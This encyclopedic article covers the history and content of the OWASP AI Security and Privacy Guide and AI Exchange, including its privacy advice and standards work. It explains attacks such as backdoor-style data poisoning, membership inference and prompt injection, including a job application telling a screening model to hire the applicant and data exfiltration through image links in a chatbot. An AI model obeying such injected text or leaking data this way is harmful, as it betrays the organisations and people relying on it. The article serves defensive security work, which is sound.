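# The OWASP AI Security and Privacy Guide and the OWASP AI Exchange

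## How the guide began, October 2022 to mid-2023

The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online reference on how people can attack artificial intelligence (AI) systems and how to protect those systems. Rob van der Veer, a Dutch software and security specialist, started it in October 2022 as the OWASP AI Security and Privacy Guide, and the project took its present name about a year later. According to OWASP's *0. AI Security Overview*, the introduction on the project's website, the Exchange now runs to over 300 pages, and its authors supply text for European and international standards on AI security.

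OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit whose volunteers publish free software security guidance. On its home page in mid-February 2023, OWASP reported hundreds of local chapters and tens of thousands of members. The page still used "Web" instead of "Worldwide" in the organization's name, though the change was under way.

### Threats, controls and what is different about AI

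Most of the project's text consists of threats and controls. A threat is a way that someone can attack an AI system or its data, or that the data can leak. A control is a measure that prevents a threat, detects it or limits its harm. For a website, password guessing is a threat and a limit on login attempts is a control. In a late 2023 version of the text, OWASP called a missing control a vulnerability. It also defined security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. That definition would suit any software, but OWASP adapted it to AI by adding that "modification" includes manipulating a model's behaviour in unwanted ways.

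An attacker can do that without changing any code. In machine learning, the dominant kind of AI, a training algorithm, rather than an engineer, derives a program's rules from examples, called training data. The resulting model applies those rules to new input. Training data is therefore an asset that ordinary software does not have, and anyone who can alter it can alter the program. Security specialists call such tampering data poisoning.

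In *AI is just software*, the opening keynote of an OWASP conference in Lisbon, Van der Veer (2024) explained poisoning using the example of a missile. Its makers train a model on pictures of aircraft labelled "friendly" or "enemy" so that the missile will never hit an airliner. An attacker gets into the picture database and adds pictures of friendly aircraft with a red dot on them, labelled "enemy". The model learns that a red dot means an enemy. Testing does not reveal the problem because no aircraft in the test set has a red dot. Once the missile is in the air, the attacker can make it target a commercial plane by shining a laser dot on the plane. Van der Veer recalled that "you could hear a pin drop" when he used the same example in 2023 at a conference on military AI in The Hague.

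Training a model also brings real data into the development environment. Programmers normally test software with invented records and keep the real ones in the live system, but a model has to learn from real data, which is often personal. According to OWASP's *3. Development-time threats*, organisations therefore have to extend their data protection from the live system to the development environment. Data can leak from there. Van der Veer pointed out that engineers often run open-source components while training a model, and that those components have access to the data too.

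Attackers can use a finished model to learn about its training data, even if the data set itself is well guarded. OWASP described two such attacks in late 2023. In model inversion, an attacker queries the model repeatedly, adjusting the input to raise the model's confidence, until part of the training data reappears. In membership inference, the attacker inputs something that identifies a person, such as a portrait, and judges from the model's confidence whether that person was in the training set. If the training set consists of patients with a particular disease, revealing that someone is in it is a serious disclosure in itself.

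The last difference is that attackers can manipulate a model through its input. A spammer who picks words carefully can get an email past a detection model, and small changes to a traffic sign may fool a self-driving car. OWASP calls this evasion. Language models brought a variant called prompt injection, in which someone puts instructions in text the model reads to make it behave in ways its operator does not want. In Lisbon, van der Veer showed an ordinary job application whose last line told the reader to forget all previous instructions and hire the applicant. A language model screening applications would receive that line along with the rest. He compared this to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own program on someone else's machine. He also called the problem impossible to solve, because natural language separates instructions from other text less strictly than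 most computer languages do. Separating untrusted input from instructions helps somewhat, but his firmer advice was not to use AI at all for some purposes.

### "AI is just software"

Van der Veer had built AI systems himself. By 2024 he counted 32 years in AI, security and privacy, as a data scientist, hacker, programmer and chief executive. In the 1990s his teams worked without engineering standards for AI. "We made a bit of a mess," he said in Lisbon, and some of the projects failed because they became too complex. At the time of the Guide he was a senior director at Software Improvement Group (SIG), a company that helps clients assess and improve their software, and he had set up its AI, security and privacy practices.

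Much of his other work was getting standards to fit together. With a team at OWASP he created OpenCRE, a catalogue of security requirements that links each requirement to the standards and guidelines that cover it. A developer who knows a requirement from one standard can use OpenCRE to find its counterpart in another. He was also the lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, the international standard on the lifecycle of AI systems, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. It was published in December 2023, so he was still writing it when the Guide began.

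ISO/IEC 5338 takes an existing standard for the software lifecycle, number 12207, and adds what is specific to AI. According to the slides for van der Veer (2024), *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls*, most stages keep their familiar software engineering names, such as architecture, integration, maintenance and disposal. The new work includes collecting and labelling data, tracking where the data came from, and validating the model continuously after release, because a model can become outdated as the world changes and no longer matches its training data. The slides also include a reminder at the start of the lifecycle that regulations may forbid the application, and one at the end to consider destroying the data. Organisations sometimes confuse ISO/IEC 5338 with ISO 42001, a standard for governing AI across an organisation. According to OWASP's *1. General controls*, ISO 42001 differs in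 that it does not cover matters such as how to train a model or track its versions.

Van der Veer wanted such a standard because he objected to how people build AI. His slides list the usual defects of systems that data scientists make "in the lab": they are hard to maintain, do not scale, lack test code and documentation, and have poor security and privacy. He called the result "an accident or failure waiting to happen". In his view, AI teams learn, in their education and then in most of their jobs, to aim for a model that works, so they write quick experimental code and then forget about it. Outsiders see nothing wrong because the model may perform very well even when the system around it has these defects.

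Van der Veer's answer was that "AI is just software". He saw this as a reason for organisations to keep calm, because they already know about teams, testing, training and documentation, but also as a reason to panic, because people have a bad record of producing software.

Van der Veer relied on SIG's 2023 benchmark report for evidence. The company plotted thousands of software systems by size and maintainability, which is roughly how easily programmers can understand and change the code. Most of the AI systems scored well below the industry average. He also reported that automated tests made up 2% of the code in the AI systems, compared with 43% in the benchmark.

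A gap that wide is hard to explain away, but it supports only part of the complaint. The two figures measure maintainability and test code, not vulnerabilities or privacy breaches. Flaws are probably easier to introduce and harder to repair in messy code, but the argument about security and privacy rests on what van der Veer and his colleagues saw at clients. He did not tell the Lisbon audience how many of the systems were AI systems or how SIG had chosen them, and SIG earns its money from companies that want better software. Some of the code may also have been experimental, in which case a shortage of tests matters less.

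He recommended putting AI engineers into mixed teams with other developers, using ISO/IEC 5338 as the common way of working, and holding workshops to teach the teams to write better code. He said managers should measure code quality in short cycles but leave room for experiments, by not forcing the team to fix every violation and by setting a lower bar for technology that is far from production.

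None of this would have saved the airliner once the red dots were in the picture database, because there was no code to review and the tests would pass. Ordinary access controls might have kept the attacker out. The remaining countermeasures are mathematical. Engineers can add noise to the training data or use a smaller model with less capacity to store odd details, but both can reduce accuracy without removing the risk. Van der Veer told the security professionals in Lisbon that they could not expect to understand such techniques completely and would have to work with the AI engineers. The slogan is therefore good advice on how to organise the work, but it leaves out the attacks that other software does not face, which needed their own guide.

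### The first Guide and its first audiences

It is safer to date the guide to October 2022 than to a particular day. OWASP wrote in a 2025 PDF edition that the project started "in October 22", but the website now has "on October 22". The earlier wording agrees with the van der Veer slides, which date the project to the fourth quarter of 2022. Either way, the guide came shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it did not begin as a response to the rush of interest in chatbots.

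In February 2023, OWASP featured the Guide in the "Project Spotlight" on its home page. OWASP wrote that AI applications were on the rise, as were worries about their security and privacy. It aimed to offer "clear and actionable insights on designing, creating, testing, and procuring" AI systems that are secure and preserve privacy.

That phrase also suggests which readers OWASP had in mind. Designers, developers and testers are the usual readers of its guidance, but procurement brings in people who buy AI and may never see the training data. They need different advice because a supplier can deliver a model that someone has already poisoned, so the buyer has to ask what the supplier did to prevent poisoning.

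OWASP also wanted to build consensus. It hoped to collect ideas from people with different perspectives and bring them to agreement by "open-sourcing" its understanding of the state of the art. This was a natural ambition for someone who had spent years linking standards to one another, and it later gave the Exchange its name.

The Guide covered both security and privacy, which overlap. Model inversion is an attack on a system and, if the training data describes people, also a breach of their privacy. Other privacy questions involve no attacker, such as whether a company may reuse its customers' data to train a model. OWASP distinguished security from privacy in roughly this way in late 2023. Engin Bozdag, Uber's principal privacy architect, helped to create the Guide, according to USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences. He holds a doctorate in AI ethics and also worked on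 ISO 31700, a standard for designing products with privacy in mind from the start.

The first talk on OWASP's list of the project's presentations is "Attacking and Protecting Artificial Intelligence", which van der Veer gave at the OWASP conference in Dublin on 15 February 2023. He later described it as a structured walk through AI security theory. The blogger ismisepaul (2023) estimated that about 500 people attended the conference, and thought its theme, if it had one, was threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance what could go wrong with a system.

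In his Lisbon keynote he reused a slide from Dublin that showed training pictures of huskies and wolves. A model had learned to tell the two apart perfectly, but when its engineers checked which parts of the pictures it relied on, they found it was using the background. All the wolves stood in snow, and the model had learned to recognise snow. Nobody had attacked the model, but the case is relevant to security because it shows that a model can get every answer right for a reason its makers would reject. An attacker who poisons a model exploits the fact that correct answers can hide such flaws.

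Eight days after Dublin, van der Veer introduced the Guide on The Application Security Podcast, hosted by Chris Romeo and Robert Hurlbut. According to the show notes, they discussed the Guide's scope, the threats that AI introduces and how to mitigate them, how AI engineering differs from regular software engineering, and the pitfalls that AI engineers typically fall into. The fullest statements of the "AI is software" argument date from 2024, but the notes indicate that he was already discussing its main concerns alongside the Guide within about four months of the Guide's start.

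OWASP lists two more appearances that year under the Guide's original name. On 4 July van der Veer gave a webinar for SIG, "AI Security in 13 minutes", and on 6 September he was a guest on The MLSecOps Podcast, which covers machine learning security. The episode's title referred to a "holistic approach" to the AI lifecycle and protection through "people, processes & technology". Most of these first audiences worked in security. The data scientists whose habits he wanted to change were harder to reach through an OWASP conference or an application security podcast.

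## What the guide says about privacy

Privacy was in the Guide's title from the start, and the Exchange still has a separate page on it. The June 2026 version of that page, OWASP's *AI Privacy*, has nearly the same wording as the August 2025 PDF edition. The list of duties is older, since van der Veer credited the Guide with much the same list in his February 2024 slides.

OWASP divides privacy into two parts in the heading "Privacy = personal data protection + respect for further individual rights", which appears in a copy dated April 2026 and hosted by the examination institute EXIN. Protecting personal data is security work. It means keeping the data in training sets, inputs and outputs from leaking or changing, and keeping the model from misbehaving in ways that harm people, such as triggering a fraud investigation of an innocent person. The further rights come from laws such as the GDPR,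 the European Union's main privacy law, and apply even if there is no attacker.

The division helps an organisation assign work. Three of the four types of privacy control in Van der Veer's slides are security controls: protecting personal data, minimising it, and limiting the impact of what a model does. Only the fourth, which covers matters such as consent and the right to object, adds work that a security team would not otherwise do.

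Discrimination does not fit neatly under either security or privacy. OWASP mentions it under security, as a harm that can follow if a model's behaviour goes wrong, and mentions fairness among the individual rights. This makes some sense, because both attackers and ordinary historical data can make a model discriminate, but the security and privacy teams could each assume that the other is dealing with it.

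The practical advice comes under eight headings: use limitation, fairness, data minimisation, transparency, privacy rights, accuracy, consent and model attacks. OWASP generally advises engineers to treat personal data as "radioactive gold", something valuable that they should not hoard, share freely or lose track of.

### What goes into the training data

Use limitation means that an organisation should not collect data for one purpose and then train a model on it for another. People provide data with a particular use in mind, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for each use. In OWASP's example, a company that collects a user's phone number to make logging in safer may not use it for targeted advertising. Engineers should write down the purpose and legal basis before collecting data, and make an anonymised copy if colleagues want the data for an incompatible purpose.

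One of OWASP's examples here is misleading. OWASP describes an algorithm that decides who may join the army based on how much weight people can lift and how fast they run, and presents it as a use that may be unfair to one sex without involving personal data. The algorithm could plausibly be unfair, but the recruiting office has to know whose results it is looking at, and under the GDPR any information about an identifiable person is personal data. An engineer who takes the example literally might conclude that privacy law does not apply.

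OWASP's reason for data minimisation, given in its general controls, is that data an organisation does not have cannot leak. Minimisation is easier with AI in one respect, because models often handle missing fields better than ordinary applications do. OWASP tells engineers to use 10,000 records instead of a million if that is enough for an experiment, to round times to the hour, and to cut latitude and longitude to two decimals if they only need to know the city. Two decimals mark out a strip about 1.1 kilometres from north to south. The strip covers thousands of people in a city but may cover only one farm in the countryside, so rounding reduces the risk without making the data anonymous. OWASP also warns that removing names is often not enough, because a person's locations, times and visited websites can reveal who they are.

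OWASP also recommends obscuring user IDs and other links between records. Taken too far, this would make it impossible to find a person's data when they ask for it to be deleted. The sensible compromise in the general controls is to keep certain identifiers for these requests but leave them out of training.

OWASP provides a checklist for consent. An organisation should ask before it collects the data, ask separately for each purpose, keep the request out of the general terms of service, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. OWASP says that employers cannot rely on their employees' consent, because consent means little if people cannot refuse. Consent is also unsuitable for fraud detection, because a company cannot ask fraudsters for permission to detect their fraud. In such cases, the organisation needs one of the GDPR's other legal grounds. The last item on the checklist, deleting the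 data and retraining the model if someone withdraws consent, is the most expensive.

### Federated learning and differential privacy

OWASP recommends two techniques for learning from personal data while exposing less of it. One is federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the data in one place. Suppose three hospitals want a joint model for reading scans. Each trains a copy on its own patients' scans and sends the adjusted copy to a coordinator, who averages the three and sends the result back for another round. The hospitals never pool their scans. OWASP lists this as a way to achieve use limitation, which is only partly right, since the hospitals still have to establish that they may use their patients' data for this purpose. The finished model may also reveal something about the patients.

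Differential privacy deals with that last problem. On the privacy page, OWASP loosely describes it as altering data until it is "sufficiently unrecognizable". OWASP explains it better in its general controls, where it says that the result of an analysis should be essentially the same whether or not any one person's data is included. In the usual mathematical definition, for any two data sets that differ only in one person's record, the probability of any set of results under one is at most e^ε times its probability under the other. That factor is about 1.11 when ε is 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε is 1. Analysts meet the condition by adding random noise, scaled to how much one person could change the result. A smaller ε gives more privacy and usually a less accurate model.

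### What people can ask for

Transparency is partly for the people a model makes decisions about. OWASP points to Article 22 of the GDPR, which in some circumstances lets them demand human intervention and contest an automated decision. OWASP also includes a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, although the GDPR puts that in Articles 13 to 15. Colleagues such as auditors need to understand the system too. The guide also says to record which model made which decision about a person, and when.

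OWASP lists the requests an organisation must be able to handle under privacy rights. People can ask for a copy of their data, preferably in a machine-readable format, have it corrected or erased, or object to a particular use, such as training a model.

Under the accuracy heading, the guide gives an example of why such requests matter. If a company records the wrong phone number for a customer, and that number is linked to fraud, the customer may lose access to the service. OWASP tells organisations to have a process for fixing such errors quickly and to check periodically that their data comes from reliable sources. The customer can hardly ask for a correction without first learning that the phone number was the problem, so the headings depend on one another here.

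OWASP also recommends privacy impact assessments, in which an organisation works out a system's privacy risks in advance. It warns that standard assessments may overlook typical AI problems, including bias, new errors after retraining, and attacks on the model.

### Attacks that reveal training data

Under the last heading, model attacks, OWASP refers readers to its security pages. The main examples are membership inference, which reveals whether someone's data was in the training set, and model inversion, which reconstructs part of the set. OWASP's *2. Input threats* explains that these attacks work because a model with a lot of capacity can store details of individual records as well as general patterns. If it stores more than it needs, which engineers call overfitting, its confidence may reveal that a record was in the training set. OWASP therefore prefers smaller models. It also suggests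 limiting how many queries a user can make and hiding the model's confidence scores.

Those last two measures work only if the attacker has to go through the organisation's own interface. MIT's *Data Privacy and Security*, part of a university course, gives the example of a hospital that wants to stop anyone from telling whether a given patient was in its training data. The hospital might assume that the attacker has the complete model and medical data from other institutions to compare against. A query limit would not stop that attacker, so the hospital has to rely on how it trained the model. Differential privacy and a modest model size therefore matter more for any model it plans to publish.

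In late 2023 OWASP rated both attacks as "low to zero risks" for generative AI. It was more worried that such systems would simply output personal data from their training sets. OWASP warns that users can get around an instruction not to reveal personal data, so a filter should check the output as well. If the system sends its answer in pieces, a filter that checks each piece separately will miss a phone number split across two of them.

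### Fairness and the student example

OWASP defines fairness as handling personal data in ways that people expect and that do not cause them unjustified harm. It tells organisations to assess fairness especially when an algorithm makes significant decisions about people, such as denying them a service. It admits there is no agreed way to measure fairness. One metric compares how often a model selects members of different groups, while another compares how often it wrongly flags them. A third, called unawareness, only requires that the model is not given the protected attribute, such as gender.

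OWASP says that a model is sometimes more accurate if it discriminates, and that an organisation should abandon the algorithm if it cannot be accurate enough without discriminating. For fraud detection, that could mean picking transactions to check at random.

OWASP then gives an example of how a model can discriminate even without historical bias in the data. A university wants to pick students for a special mathematics programme, and its data set contains each student's study programme and mathematics test score. Computer science students score best, and most of them are men, so the model selects more men. OWASP concludes that this bias is "impossible to counter" without gender data.

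A hypothetical example shows that this goes too far. Suppose there are 200 students and 100 places. Programme A has 80 men and 20 women, programme B has 40 men and 60 women, and A has the better scores. A model that has learned only to prefer A selects everyone in A, which is 67% of the men and 25% of the women. If the university instead draws half of each programme by lot, it selects on average 40 men and 10 women from A, and 20 men and 30 women from B. That is 50% of each sex, and the university doesn't need to know anyone's gender to do it.

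The lottery is less accurate than taking all of A. If 70 students in A and 30 in B are strong at mathematics, taking all of A finds 70 strong students, and the lottery finds about 50. But the university has better options if it has test scores for the applicants themselves, and not just for the earlier students it trained the model on. The table assumes that the test ranks every strong student above every weaker one, and that men and women within each programme do equally well.

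| How the university fills 100 places | Men selected | Women selected | Strong students found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of programme A | 80 (67%) | 20 (25%) | 70 |
| Half of each programme by lot | 60 (50%) | 40 (50%) | 50 |
| Top half of each programme by score | 60 (50%) | 40 (50%) | 80 |
| Top 100 students by score | 68 (57%) | 32 (40%) | 100 |

Ranking all the students by score is more accurate and more balanced than taking everyone in programme A, so much of the bias in this version comes from judging students by their programme. Removing the rest of the gap would mean losing 20 strong students. That is a hard choice, but the university can make it without gender data.

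OWASP comes close to saying that gender data isn't needed. Just before the example, it says that correcting for bias requires the protected attribute or a proxy, meaning something correlated with it. Study programme is a proxy for gender in this example. Random selection, which OWASP suggests for fraud detection, doesn't need gender data either.

Without gender data, the university cannot measure the gap. It would not know that the figures were 67% and 25%, or whether its remedy had worked. If women in programme B scored lower than the men there, taking the top half of each programme would still favour men, and nobody would notice. Ryan Baker, writing for the OECD about education, warned that privacy rules were heading towards making algorithmic bias impossible to fix, because schools could not collect the data needed to detect it. Data2X's *Gender Data and Equitable AI* (2025) makes a similar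 point about worldwide gaps in gender data. Minimisation and fairness therefore conflict, and OWASP could have done more to reconcile them. One option is to store gender data separately from the training set and let only the people checking for bias use it.

### Retraining after every erasure

OWASP calls retraining a model "good practice" after an erasure request, but says more firmly that the model "should be re-trained" after a withdrawal of consent. Retraining makes sense in both cases because a model can retain traces of a record that the organisation has deleted. OWASP does not discuss the cost of retraining or how soon it should happen.

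Retraining after each withdrawal of consent is little trouble for a spam filter that trains overnight, but training a large language model can take weeks or months on thousands of processors. If ten people a day withdrew consent, a company that followed the advice literally would have to retrain its model 3,650 times a year. The realistic approach is to collect the requests, leave those people's data out of the next scheduled training run, and filter the model's output until then. OWASP's advice would be better if it said this and suggested a maximum delay.

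The GDPR does not mention retraining. It requires organisations to erase personal data in certain circumstances, but withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. Much therefore depends on whether the model itself contains personal data. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that developers cannot simply assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. That depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. The opinion does not create a duty to retrain after every request, but developers still have to consider the model, and regulators can even order its deletion if the developer trained it unlawfully.

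Researchers have been looking for ways to remove a record's influence with less computation than retraining the whole model, which is called machine unlearning. One method is to split the training data into, for example, 20 parts, train a separate model on each, and combine their answers. Erasing a record then requires retraining on only a twentieth of the data, but accuracy may suffer because each model has less data to learn from. Other methods adjust the finished model directly. These need even less computation, but it is harder to show that they worked, because a determined attacker may still be able to extract a record that the model no longer repeats in normal use. Membership inference can serve as a test. If the attack can still pick out the erased person, the unlearning failed. OWASP does not mention unlearning on its privacy page, which is a notable gap because its advice relies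 heavily on retraining.

### The limits of the page and its summary of the AI Act

OWASP does not guarantee that following the page will satisfy privacy law, and it refers readers elsewhere for general privacy engineering. It also warns data protection officers "not to drag everything into your responsibilities", because many debates about AI concern human rights, social justice or safety, and only part of them concerns privacy, though someone in the organisation still has to handle the non-privacy issues.

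That is good advice, but OWASP does not quite follow it, because the page ends with a summary of the whole EU AI Act. Regulators keep the two subjects further apart. The EDPS (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued its guidance on generative AI as a privacy regulator and expressly not in its role under the AI Act. (OWASP also credits the EDPS with a definition of fairness that, according to the link in the 2025 PDF edition, comes from the European Data Protection Board.)

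OWASP's summary of the AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. This still works as a rough outline, but parts of the summary were out of date by June 2026. OWASP writes that practices with unacceptable risk "will be banned", although the bans have applied since February 2025. The summary also includes little about general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Act regulates those models by their capabilities, under a chapter that lawmakers added to the 2021 proposal. One of OWASP's links for the Act still led to that proposal in the August 2025 edition.

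The law has also changed since. The European Parliament announced in a press release of 16 June, *AI Act* (2026), that it had approved simpler rules and a ban on "nudifier" apps. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the resulting amendment as the first major revision to how the Act takes effect. The amendment delays some requirements and lightens the obligations of smaller organisations. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the deadline for standalone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027. OWASP could not have covered all of this in June, but its summary gives no deadlines, which a company needs to plan its work.

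OWASP's least reliable claim is that generative AI must disclose which copyrighted sources its makers used and must prevent illegal content, and that OpenAI could face a "10 billion dollar fine" for breaking this rule. On copyright, the Act as published in 2024 requires only a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content and a policy for complying with copyright law. The fine looks wrong too. The 2024 text caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a $10 billion fine would require a turnover of about $333 billion. Mills gives a higher ceiling of €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, which do not include failing to disclose training data. Even at 7%, the turnover would have to be about $143 billion.

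OWASP gives no calculation for its figure, which it had already published in August 2025. For classifying a system or estimating a penalty, the European Commission's *AI Act* page is a better starting point than the summary, and the 2025 edition also links to it.

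## How the guide became the AI Exchange, late 2023 and 2024

The OWASP Foundation introduced the "OWASP AI exchange" in a press release of 24 October 2023, when the Guide was a year old. The German site Security-Insider (2023) carried the release. The foundation wanted experts around the world to work together on AI security and the coming regulation, and van der Veer's employer, SIG, supplied a threat model for them to start from. In the same release, also published on the portal PresseBox, van der Veer asked specialists to contribute through GitHub, a website where people edit shared files.

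OWASP also tried to recruit governments. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*, OWASP published an open letter that asked attendees of the summit at Bletchley Park, England, on 1 and 2 November to join the Exchange, and warned of "a Babel of standards". The governments had not responded when the article appeared.

At first the Exchange was a working document inside the Guide project. OWASP took contributions through GitHub and a Word document, and planned to copy the results into the Guide periodically. It told readers their help was "urgently needed" because the people writing the security standard for the AI Act wanted input by around mid-December. The early page with these details also covers guidelines that the British and American cybersecurity agencies published in late November 2023, so this version probably dates from the few weeks before that deadline.

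The name changed gradually, although OWASP now describes the change as a rebranding one year after the start. In May 2024 van der Veer still called "OWASP AI Exchange" a working title for content from his Guide project, and in July he signed an email as leader of the "AI security and privacy guide - including the AI Exchange".

The move to owaspai.org also took place in stages. In October 2023, the address led only to the GitHub repository, according to the trade site CIO Influence. OWASP later built a website there with better navigation and put a notice on the old page directing readers to it. The site was running by 12 December 2024, when van der Veer's slides linked to individual pages on it.

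### Driving standards without setting one

OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* states the project's position as "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards". Volunteers cannot give their own text the legal weight of a formal standard. If the European Commission accepts a standard for the AI Act, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. OWASP is not one of the national delegations that vote on these standards, but it could give the delegates text that was good enough to use.

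The Exchange's copyright terms make that easy. OWASP publishes it under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone copy and change the text without permission or attribution, though OWASP would like a mention "if possible". Standards bodies hold the copyright in their standards and usually sell them, so they could not easily use text under a licence that requires the result to stay free. An attribution requirement would also be awkward, because standards do not normally credit their authors.

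The charter's roadmap has the volunteers finish a version 0.9, review it, release version 1.0 and then feed that into the AI Act and ISO/IEC 27090, the international standards project on AI security. In practice, the draft went in before those steps were finished. OWASP described the early page as "all draft and work in progress" while telling experts that standard makers were already using it. The committees review what they receive, so this early use of a draft is less of a concern. OWASP has since become less modest about its aim, writing by October 2026 that the Exchange's qualities were "effectively and informally" making it "the standard in AI security".

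In his slides of 19 February 2024, van der Veer wrote that the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that write the technical standards for the AI Act, had adopted content from the Exchange "verbatim". CEN/CENELEC does not appear to have confirmed this publicly, and the other records about it also come from van der Veer.

Those records do show how the text could have got in. Van der Veer (2024), in *CEN/CENELEC Liaison summary*, told OWASP's board that OWASP's influence had depended entirely on him, because he represented the Netherlands in the security working group. Some people at CEN/CENELEC had questioned OWASP's status, since it is not an official standards body. OWASP therefore applied in January 2024 to become a liaison partner, which would let it see drafts, send contributions and attend meetings for about $700 a year per working group. The member countries approved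 the application in a six-week vote, but in early July van der Veer was still waiting for CEN/CENELEC to confirm that it had received OWASP's signature.

He was well placed to know what was in the draft, so there is no particular reason to doubt that it contained passages from the Exchange. But "adopted" can hardly mean more than that. In *AI and OWASP*, van der Veer (2024) repeated the claim on 12 December and, on the same slide, called the AI Act standard the "current big challenge". According to *OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025), the draft went out for consultation on 7 February 2025, almost a year after the first claim. Comparing the committee's early drafts with the Exchange would settle this, but such drafts are not normally public, and under CC0 the committee had no duty to credit its source.

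### Three attack surfaces

Van der Veer was mainly offering the committee a way of organising threats. His 2024 slides group them by three attack surfaces, the places where an attack enters. Attackers can use the model's input, sending text or images as any user would. They can interfere with development by getting into the engineers' environment or by corrupting data or models that the engineers obtain from others. They can also break into the running system around the finished model. A letter beside most threats indicates what the attack harms.

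| What the attack harms | Through the model's input | During development | In the running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Evasion, prompt injection | Data poisoning, model poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Secrecy of training data | Disclosure in output, model inversion, membership inference | Training data leak | – |
| The owner's intellectual property | Model theft by querying | Model theft from the engineers | Theft of the deployed model |
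| Availability | Overloading the model | – | – |
| Secrecy of input | – | – | Input leak |

Two entries under the running system have no letter: ordinary attacks, such as password guessing, and model output that contains an attack, such as a script that runs in a reader's browser when a website displays the answer. By August 2025 OWASP had added a sixth kind of impact that covers both, harm to assets that are not specific to AI. It had also grouped the impacts by whether the attacker wants to disclose, deceive or disrupt.

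Model theft appears three times in the table, although the owner's loss is much the same each time. An intruder can copy the parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a file on the live server. Someone else might take them from the system where a data scientist stores versions of the model. A customer with no special access can send the model many inputs and train an imitation on the answers.

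OWASP keeps these threats apart because it wants to lead readers from each one to the controls that work against it. For the live server, it recommends protecting the stored model and obscuring its contents. For the data scientist's files, it recommends securing the development environment and separating the data in it. Against the customer, it recommends access control, monitoring and query limits, since encrypting the model file would not stop someone from copying the model by querying it. OWASP notes in its November 2026 text that stealing the parameters can give thieves an exact copy, whereas querying gives them only an approximation.

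The disadvantage is that real attacks can cross from one surface to another. Van der Veer's missile attack, for example, involves both development and input. OWASP deals with this by listing "evasion after data poisoning" separately under input.

The February 2024 slides also sort 51 controls into five groups:

- Governance has six controls, which bring AI into an organisation's existing risk management, security management and software development.
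- IT security has 18. Eleven are conventional measures, such as protecting stored models and checking suppliers, and three are conventional measures that need adapting, such as monitoring. Only four are new, including one that keeps untrusted input apart from instructions.
- Data science has 17. Engineers apply 11 of them while building the model, for example by training it on examples of attacks, and six while it runs, for example by detecting odd input.
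- Data limitation has four, which amount to collecting less data, disguising it and deleting it sooner.
- Limiting unwanted behaviour has six, including human oversight and giving the model few privileges.

These numbers fit fairly well with van der Veer's slogan that AI is just software, since most of the controls are ordinary management or security work, though a third are data science.

The last two groups depend more on what an attack harms than on where it enters. On the slides, data limitation is labelled with the letters for training data, intellectual property and input, and the controls on unwanted behaviour with the letter for model behaviour. Attack surface is therefore more useful for deciding how to prevent an attack, and impact for deciding how to limit the damage if prevention fails.

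### Applying the method to a company chatbot

OWASP's early page has a seven-step risk analysis for working out which of the many threats and controls matter to a company. Suppose a company's employees ask a chatbot about internal documents, and the chatbot runs on a language model hosted by a supplier. When someone asks about parental leave, the system searches the documents, adds the relevant passages to the question and sends it all to the model. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

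The company begins by discarding threats that do not apply. It did not train the model, so poisoned training data is the supplier's responsibility, although the company would still suffer if the model gave its staff wrong answers. It does not own the model, so it need not worry about model theft. OWASP's early advice was to treat the documents like training data, so the company has to consider both tampering and leaks. Retrieved passages also count as input, and they will often be confidential. Prompt injection still applies because a job application like the one van der Veer showed in Lisbon could end up among the documents.

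In its October 2026 text, OWASP adds that prompt injection may remain theoretical if the company's only concern is leaks and the system cannot send data to an attacker. The second condition is harder to establish than it sounds, because a chatbot without access to email can still leak data if its chat window displays images. An attacker can hide instructions for the model to include a picture from the attacker's server and put confidential text in the picture's address. When the employee's browser loads the picture, it sends that text to the attacker.

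Next, the company decides who handles each remaining threat. The supplier has to protect the model and the computers it runs on, and the company looks after the documents, the search system and the chat window. OWASP suggests recording this in a responsibility matrix, which both sides can check for gaps.

The company then has to find out whether the supplier does its part. OWASP suggests asking where the model runs, how long the supplier keeps prompts, what it logs and whether it trains on customers' input. The answers need careful reading, because a "private instance" may mean only a private connection to a model that other customers share. A diagram in van der Veer's December 2024 slides shows that the prompt is encrypted while it crosses the internet but readable on the supplier's computers, since the model could not process it otherwise. OWASP is not very worried about suppliers secretly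 training on customers' data, because it thinks this would become known. A contract clause would be better protection. If the supplier will not answer, the company can accept the risk, add protections of its own or go elsewhere.

When choosing controls, the company weighs what each would cost against the risk it reduces. Permissions are probably the most urgent. OWASP warns that the search index rarely enforces the access rights of the original files, so an employee who asks about salaries could receive passages from a file they are not allowed to open. The system should search only what the person asking may read. The company can also leave its most sensitive files out of the index, block external images and make sure browsers treat the model's answers as text rather than code. Limiting the number of questions helps prevent overload but does little against a hidden instruction, which only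 has to work once.

Finally, somebody has to accept the risks that remain. The supplier may still log some prompts, and a planted document may still cause a wrong answer about parental leave. If management finds these risks unacceptable, the company can run a smaller model on its own computers, though the answers will typically be worse. If the company goes ahead, it still has to monitor the system and prepare for incidents.

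The method is better at ruling out threats than at ranking the rest. The early page told companies to consider the level of risk but gave them little help in estimating it. By August 2025, OWASP had expanded the seven steps to ten and added advice on judging likelihood and impact, but two careful teams could still reach different conclusions.

### What OWASP corrected

In late 2023 OWASP listed prompt injection under application security, alongside conventional attacks on the running system. It classed jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safety rules, as a form of evasion, so closely related attacks were in different chapters. This was a mistake by OWASP's own logic, because both attacks enter through the model's input. Van der Veer's February 2024 slides already listed prompt injection under input, and it has its own section in the August 2025 edition.

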